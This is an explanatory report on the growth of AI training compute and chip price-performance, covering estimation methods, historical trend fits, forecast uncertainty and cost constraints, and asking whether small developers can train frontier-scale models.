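# Trends in AI hardware and training compute, and whether small developers can train very large models

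## What the two questions ask, and the quantities they turn on

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a large language model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, which specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), perform in enormous numbers in parallel. For more than a decade, the amount of arithmetic in the largest training runs has multiplied year after year, while chips have come to deliver more arithmetic per dollar.

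Forecasters want to know whether both trends are steady enough to extrapolate. Others ask whether cheaper computing will let small firms, universities or individuals train models on the scale of the leading laboratories. If computing keeps getting cheaper, everyone should eventually be able to afford to train a model of a given size, but they will catch up with the leading laboratories only if the scale of those laboratories' models stays the same.

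Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $2 million. It estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about $500 million. A dollar therefore bought roughly six and a half times as much arithmetic in the later run, but the run cost 250 times as much. At Grok 4's rate, $2 million would pay for enough arithmetic to train GPT-3 about six times, but only 0.4% of the arithmetic needed to train Grok 4.

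### Operations, speed and price

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second, so it measures speed rather than total work. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's original two-week training run would take under two hours on Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The run would take the same number of FLOP, but Colossus would perform them at more than a hundred times the original FLOP/s. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done by a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

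Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and the figure normally covers only the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run.

Developers often do not publish a model's training compute, so outsiders estimate it. One method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves (typically 30–50% in large runs). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, applies this method to an image model that took 2,500 chip-days to train on a chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds a day, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

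Such estimates can be rough. Epoch AI grades its own as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, and its example of the least precise grade is the GPT-4 estimate, which relies on secondhand reports. A threefold error barely affects a trend that spans a ten-thousandfold rise, but it matters more in judging whether one run cost $20 million or $60 million.

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, and it depends on whether the dollar buys the chip or rents it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's peak FLOP/s by its inflation-adjusted purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. A developer who rents pays by the chip-hour, and the rent has to cover all of those things plus the owner's margin. A hypothetical chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that sells for $25,000 offers 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per purchase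 dollar. If it rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, each rental dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of actual work. The two measures need not move together, since a shortage can push up rents while the chip stays the same.

### Growth rates and straight lines

A quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year follows C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, where C₀ is the starting value and t the number of years. On an ordinary axis the curve is close to useless. With fivefold growth the values run 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125, and the first four all lie in the bottom 4% of the chart. Taking logarithms gives

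log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. So on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward means multiplication by ten (an "order of magnitude"), steady exponential growth looks straight. When writers on AI hardware speak of a trend line, they nearly always mean a line on such an axis. There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which condenses many test results into one number, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that is a straight line on an ordinary axis.

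Extending a straight line by a year adds the same amount as the year before on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it multiplies the value by the same factor again, and somebody has to build and pay for the result. Logarithmic charts also make a fit look tighter than it is, because a run with twice the compute that the line predicts sits less than a third of a tenfold step above it. A fitted line can also average over periods with very different growth rates. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per purchase dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, but that figure combines a nearly flat period to mid-2024 with roughly yearly doubling after it.

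Growth factors and doubling times carry the same information. To convert, find the number of months T for which g^(T/12) = 2, which gives

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

Training compute for frontier language models, meaning those trained with the most compute at the time, has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It therefore doubles every 5.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 5). Chip performance per purchase dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, so it doubles about every 21 months.

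Together, these two rates imply that frontier training runs are getting more expensive. If the compute in a frontier run grows fivefold in a year and a dollar of hardware buys 1.49 times as much compute, the cost should rise by a factor of about 5 / 1.49, or 3.4, which is close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports. Cottier and colleagues found slower growth, a factor of 2.4 a year, in data from late 2015 to 2023. At either rate, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a smaller fraction of a frontier run each year, even though each operation gets cheaper.

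### Where training compute comes from

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training text, there is a more direct way to estimate training compute:

C = 6 × N × D.

N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time the model trains on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI study of how performance improves with size, data and compute.

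The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue into the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

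*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the compute DeepMind spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, could have trained a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times as many tokens. DeepMind then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better than Gopher. The two runs used about the same compute, since the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and Epoch AI estimates 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much training went into a model, or to how good it is.

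The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation in which each token draws on the tokens before it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) identifies this omission as the formula's only important error. Under the assumptions of Kaplan and colleagues, the missing part is n/(12d) times the part counted, where n is the length of text the model handles at once, in tokens, and d is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token. For a width of 12,288, that is about 1% at 2,048 tokens and nearly 90% at 131,072. The estimate is therefore good for training on short passages but too low for training on very long ones.

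### Two meanings of "very large"

The N in the formula is easy to get wrong, because many recent models do not use all of their parameters on every token. A dense model does. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all the adjustable numbers it contains, and its active parameters are the ones that process a given token. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write the relation as

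total = always-on + (number of experts × size of one expert),

active = always-on + (experts chosen × size of one expert).

Suppose that two developers each train a model with 500 billion total parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The dense model uses all 500 billion on every token, so its training compute is 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other model has 20 billion always-on parameters and 128 experts of 3.75 billion each, which also makes 500 billion. Its router picks 8 experts per token, so 50 billion parameters are active and training takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The headline size is the same and the compute differs tenfold. (Nothing in this arithmetic makes the two models equally capable.)

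The saving in money will probably be less than tenfold. Tao and colleagues point out that a developer must still store every expert, and some of the work of updating and synchronising parameters across chips grows with the total parameter count. If the mixture-of-experts run achieves only half the useful FLOP/s per chip, a tenfold saving in operations becomes a fivefold saving in chip-hours. Still, the gap between total and active parameters has become wide in practice. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones.

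A "very large model" can therefore mean one with many parameters or one trained with a great deal of compute. A small firm may train a model with a very large total parameter count while using far less compute than frontier developers, so reports that give only the total parameter count do not show whether the firm has caught up.

"Training" can mean training from scratch, fine-tuning or distillation. Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so all of the model's abilities come from that training. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model on much less data. Someone else may have trained that model, and it is often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the formula above, 14,000 times less than training Chinchilla took. Distillation trains one model, usually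 a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The new model may start with random parameters, but it benefits from the older model's training, and its compute figure excludes the compute used for that training. Fine-tuning and distillation give many more people access to strong models, but a developer who can do either can't necessarily train a large model from scratch.

### Who can pay for what

Whether "small" developers can train such models depends on how much money still counts as small. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish large investors who push the frontier, secondary actors with substantial budgets, and individuals or academics with little computing of their own. The middle group includes both start-ups and large companies, which is too broad for the question of access, so the table below splits it. "Small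 actor" means the first two rows, up to about $50 million for one training run. The last column converts dollars to compute at about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for about $50 million), a dense model that Meta released in 2024.

| Tier | Spending on one run | Training compute at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or university group | up to about $100,000 | up to about 8 × 10²² FLOP |
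| Small firm | $1–50 million | about 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Well-funded developer | $100 million or more | about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more |
| Leading laboratory | whatever the largest runs cost (about $500 million for Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) |

The bands are best read as orders of magnitude, and a run at $300,000 or $70 million falls between two of them. Many academics are well below the top of their band. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024, found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones, and 17% reported experiments in pre-training (the main stage of training from scratch) on models with under a billion parameters. Four of the invented chips described earlier, running for a week at 40% utilisation,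 would perform about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2, from 2019.

The dollar cost of a training run also depends heavily on which expenses are included. Epoch AI's amortised costs include only energy and the value the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million on this basis, but that the chips and other hardware used to train it cost $800 million to buy. Costs based on public cloud prices, which a small actor is more likely to pay, were about twice the amortised costs on average, so a renter at those prices would get about half the compute in the table's last column. These figures exclude staff. In the four models for which Cottier and colleagues costed the whole development, researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the total once equity was included, so a firm with $50 million to spend on everything has much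 less than that for chips.

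## Historical records of training compute, and how far they can be extrapolated

Every growth rate for training compute comes from fitting a line to compute estimates for individual models. Errors in the estimates affect the rate less than one might expect, and the choice of models affects it more. An early record, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), covered 15 systems. Epoch AI's database now tracks more than 3,700, though many lack a compute estimate.

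### How researchers build a record and fit a line

When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations in the training run directly. Otherwise it estimated the total from the hardware and training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. Both methods work for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 33% utilisation. The direct count multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the dataset, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, 2 operations per step, and 3 to cover the forward and backward passes, for a total of just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

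The two methods sometimes differ more. For a project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a better design, counting operations gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and only to the nearest order of magnitude for older ones.

To fit the trend, researchers take the logarithm of each compute estimate and fit a straight line against publication date by least squares. To get a range, they typically resample the list of models many times, allowing repeats, and refit the line to each sample. Random errors mostly cancel in such a fit, but errors that grow over time do not. This is a reason for caution about recent years, when outsiders have often had to guess both the chips used and the running time.

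### How the choice of models changes the slope

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every six months, and starting the later trend in 2012 instead made almost no difference. They also grouped separately the unusually large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015. Within that group, compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

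These results differ from two earlier ones. OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while the researcher Alex Lyzhov found that it took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues point out that both analyses fitted a single trend to few models. OpenAI's trend started with AlexNet, a model of ordinary size for its date, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large model from 2017, so it included the jump from ordinary to unusually large models as well as the growth within each group. Lyzhov's period began just after that jump, and GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

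The separate trend for large models is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. The ten-month doubling time is estimated from only 16 models, with a range of roughly 8 to 17 months.

When the same group updated the record in 2024, now as Epoch AI, it dropped this distinction and counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by compute at its release. It also tracked "notable" models, a wider set that includes highly cited, record-setting, historically important and widely used systems. The update gives a different slope for almost every way of drawing the sample:

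| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× (1.5–11.8) |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Ten largest, with them | after 2018 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
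| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |

Epoch AI left out the two AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data, which makes them unrepresentative of how developers train other models. That may be a sensible choice, but leaving out these two models changes a five-year forecast by a factor of more than three. Growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,300 over five years, compared with about 390 for growth of 3.3 times a year.

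The high figure for language models has a different cause. Developers started with small language models and scaled them up until, around 2020, they matched the largest AI models of other kinds. Growth then slowed. Epoch AI suspects that something similar happened to the whole field before 2018. Early experiments used few of the available chips, so researchers could scale up quickly, but beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but if it is right, part of the early growth cannot be repeated.

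Epoch AI settled on four- to fivefold a year as its summary of growth in training compute. In November 2026, it estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The compute of the five largest language models at any given time has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

### What became of the 2018 line

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. The 300,000-fold rise it reported from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If that trend had continued, compute would have doubled 27 more times between October 2017 and mid-2025, and the largest run would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extrapolation is too high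 by a factor of about 40,000.

At Grok 4's cost per operation, a run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would have cost about $20 trillion. OpenAI had estimated that the world spends $1 trillion a year on hardware.

OpenAI did not predict any such run, but wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term. It also wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. The extrapolation soon proved far too high. By GPT-3's release in May 2020, it implied a run more than 500 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's, but GPT-3's was 1.5 times the size.

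Much of the earlier growth came from sources that were bound to slow. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In 2018 it believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. A large company could spend ten times as much without much difficulty, but it could not repeat that increase every year.

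Lower growth rates have given better predictions. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's training compute and multiplied by four to five each year, which gave 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This was a weak test, because the growth rate was estimated partly from data for the years it was supposed to predict. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates would have put the largest run of December 2023 between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifteenfold range that includes the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

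Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out after Epoch AI had published its range of four to five times a year. Growth at that rate for 19 months from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5–6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. But this is one success over a short period, and xAI could easily have chosen a run half or twice as large.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to estimate how fast such forecasts go wrong. They studied the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester fibre, and compared two ways of thinking about a trend. In the ordinary regression, the logarithm of the cost scatters around a fixed line, so a year above the line has no bearing on the next. In the model they prefer, a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

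yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a technology's cost falls unusually far in one year, its expected cost is lower in every later year.

A forecaster at year t estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and adds it τ times to the latest value. Two things then go wrong. The shocks of the next τ years pile up, which adds τ × K² to the variance of the error. The estimate of the drift is also off by some amount, and the forecaster repeats this mistake every year, which adds another K² × τ²/m. Together,

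variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Over short horizons, shocks cause most of the forecast error. When the forecast horizon is longer than the period covered by the data (τ > m), error in the estimated drift contributes more. Also having to estimate K from the same few years of data multiplies the average squared error, measured relative to the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

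Farmer and Lafond tested this by making 6,391 forecasts from many past dates, up to 20 years ahead, and comparing them with what happened. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes before its date. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model implied, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, which makes the errors larger.

If K is 0.5, growth in a typical year differs from its average by a factor of about 1.65. With five years of data, one standard deviation of forecast error is then a factor of 1.7 after one year, 2.3 after two, 4.9 after five and almost 10 after eight. These figures are rough, because the value of K is an assumption and applying the model to training compute is an analogy. Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of making things, while a few companies decide the size of a training run.

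They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with K rising by about 0.76 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm's yearly improvement. The fastest-improving technology in their data was DNA sequencing, at 0.84 a year, while OpenAI's 2018 trend was rising at 2.4. If their relation held that far outside the range of their data, K for that trend would have been about 1.9, and a 40,000-fold miss after nearly eight years would have been only about 1.3 standard deviations. That extrapolation is too large to take literally, but it suggests that a short record of very fast growth contains little information about the distant future.

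### Two years beyond Grok 4

With Grok 4 as the starting point, the current range gives these values for the largest run:

| Growth per year | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5× | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 6× | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The estimates for mid-2027 span a little over a factor of two, but that range reflects only uncertainty about the average growth rate. With the shocks included, under the same assumptions as above, the range within one standard deviation of the middle value is about 5 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 may also be wrong, and if the true figure is half as large, every number in the table would be halved too.

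The largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the same peak speed as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation Colossus 2 would need about eight months for a run of 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Meta's Hyperion site could do the same run in just over three months if it reaches its planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could host a large run in mid-2027 are already standing or under construction. This makes a two-year extrapolation much safer than a five-year one.

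### What could bend the line

Growth in training compute comes from using more chips, running them for longer and using faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grows by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had the necessary data.

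Faster chips have thus contributed the least of the three factors. Most of the growth has come from developers buying or renting more hardware and running it for longer, and both have limits.

Epoch AI finds that training time for language models released since 2020 has grown about 1.4-fold a year. It argues that run length has a limit, because a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date gains training time by starting earlier but must commit to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L yields useful work in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs would reach this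 length in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

The argument is a weak account of how developers decide. New chips arrive in generations a year or two apart, so waiting another month usually gains nothing. Developers can also reuse their chips after the run, which removes much of the penalty for buying late. Many have trained on chips that were more than two years old. Epoch AI accepts that progress is uneven but doubts that this changes the conclusion much. A limit of somewhere under a year still seems plausible, because a company that trains for that long gives its rivals time to win its customers.

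If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. If runs also lengthen 1.4-fold a year, training compute can grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed trend. But known plans would raise the record only from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, about 2.5-fold in 14 months, while doubling every seven months would give fourfold. Developers may have sites that nobody has spotted yet, or they may train across several sites, which has its own technical difficulties.

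**Chip supply.** The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for hardware. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest training runs have therefore been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can continue only while the leading laboratories take a rising share of the world's compute. That share still has room to grow. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity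 at that date at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 17 times what it had two years before. In three months at 40% utilisation, those chips could do about ten times the computation used to train Grok 4.

In You's hypothetical example, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the whole industry. The slowdown comes sooner if other leading developers keep pace with them.

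OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that power use tripled every year for another three years, it would reach about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. For comparison, all AI computing in the world drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. OpenAI seems to expect slower growth, as its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12, its power use would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

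**Capital.** If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, the largest run will cost about $6 billion in mid-2027. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. So a lack of money need not end the trend by 2027. The companies that build the data centres are under greater financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would leave them dependent on savings, borrowing or outside investors for further growth. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. You calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer gain share, fourfold growth in their compute would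 require that spending to more than double every year. He thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Epoch AI considered several of these limits together in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Power would likely be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Delays in passing data between chips would stop growth only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029; at fourfold growth, it will do so in late 2029. The current trend would therefore bring training runs to roughly the limit of what the study considered feasible by the end of the decade. On the cost trend above, a run of that size in 2029 would cost around $50 billion, as much as OpenAI planned to spend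 on compute in all of 2026.

In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged that existing trends could continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gave why they might not were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how developers make AI, such as automating much of the research. Investors and regulators can change course within months, and we can't predict this from records of past training runs.

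### When the best model is not the largest

The best models can depart from the trend in the largest training runs even while that trend continues. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute to continue this pattern.

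The explanation is post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. They then found ways to make reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods can match the performance of an ordinary model with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving as a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies with the test.

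According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments and more specially prepared tasks, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

Savings of this kind may only delay growth in training compute. By one estimate, developers had been increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further tripling would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it acknowledged that shortages of good text and training tasks might prevent this.

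Developers also now use a larger share of their compute outside final training runs, so the final run is a less complete measure of what it takes to produce a leading model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that by 2025 about half went to serving users and half to research and training. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

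A forecast of training compute should therefore specify whether it describes the largest models or the best-performing ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant 56 times as much. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did use much more, but they did not clearly outperform their rivals. This is mildly encouraging for small developers, because the compute used to train the best models grew much more slowly in that period than the compute used to train the largest.

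It is hard to tell whether this growth has continued. By autumn 2026, fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, yet Epoch AI's summary of its findings in 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. In May 2026, You noted that data on closed frontier models had been limited since early 2025, and public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 appear to be missing. Developers may have carried out larger runs that outsiders could not measure, or they may have kept using their compute for experiments and for serving users. The fivefold rate is the best summary of the years since 2020, but the evidence for it is weakest in the most recent period, where an extrapolation has to start.

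## Price records: what a dollar of computing buys, and what it costs to rent

A training run can grow because its developer spends more or because each dollar buys more computing. Few small developers can multiply their budgets every year, but cheaper computing helps them as much as it helps large ones. The amount of computing a dollar buys in purchased chips has risen fairly steadily since 2006. Small developers mostly rent their chips, though, and rental prices rose sharply in 2026.

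### Purchase prices from 2006 to 2021

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in a 2022 study for Epoch AI, collected the price and speed of 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They measured speed on 32-bit numbers, divided it by price, and fitted an exponential trend. They then repeated the fit for several groups of chips:

| Chips counted | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per purchase dollar (95% range) | Growth per year |
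|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Models with 16-bit data, measured at 16 bits | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 35% |
| Models common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 26% |

Researchers used GPUs of average value in the early years and some of the best-value ones later, so the faster rate for machine learning chips partly reflects which chips researchers chose and may have little to do with improvements in hardware. The difference from the full set is also not statistically significant. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything under two years or over three implausible.

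Speed per dollar that doubles every 2.46 years grows nearly 70-fold in fifteen years. Raw speed in the data doubled every 2.31 years, or about 90-fold in fifteen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed a much faster pace for GPU speed, 25-fold every five years, which would be more than 15,000-fold over the same period.

### AI chips since 2023

That study counted every model once, regardless of how many units were sold. In August 2026, Epoch AI published a series that weights 24 AI chips by their quarterly unit sales from 2023 to 2025. The figure of 49% yearly growth in performance per purchase dollar comes from this series.

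The calculation multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the bit width of the numbers it works on, then divides by the chip's price. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same product, so a chip doesn't look better just because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 offers about 6.2 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar.

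For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips and divides it by all the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i runs over the 24 chips. It converts spending to constant 2025 dollars using consumer prices and fits an exponential trend to the twelve quarterly values. The 90% range for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45%.

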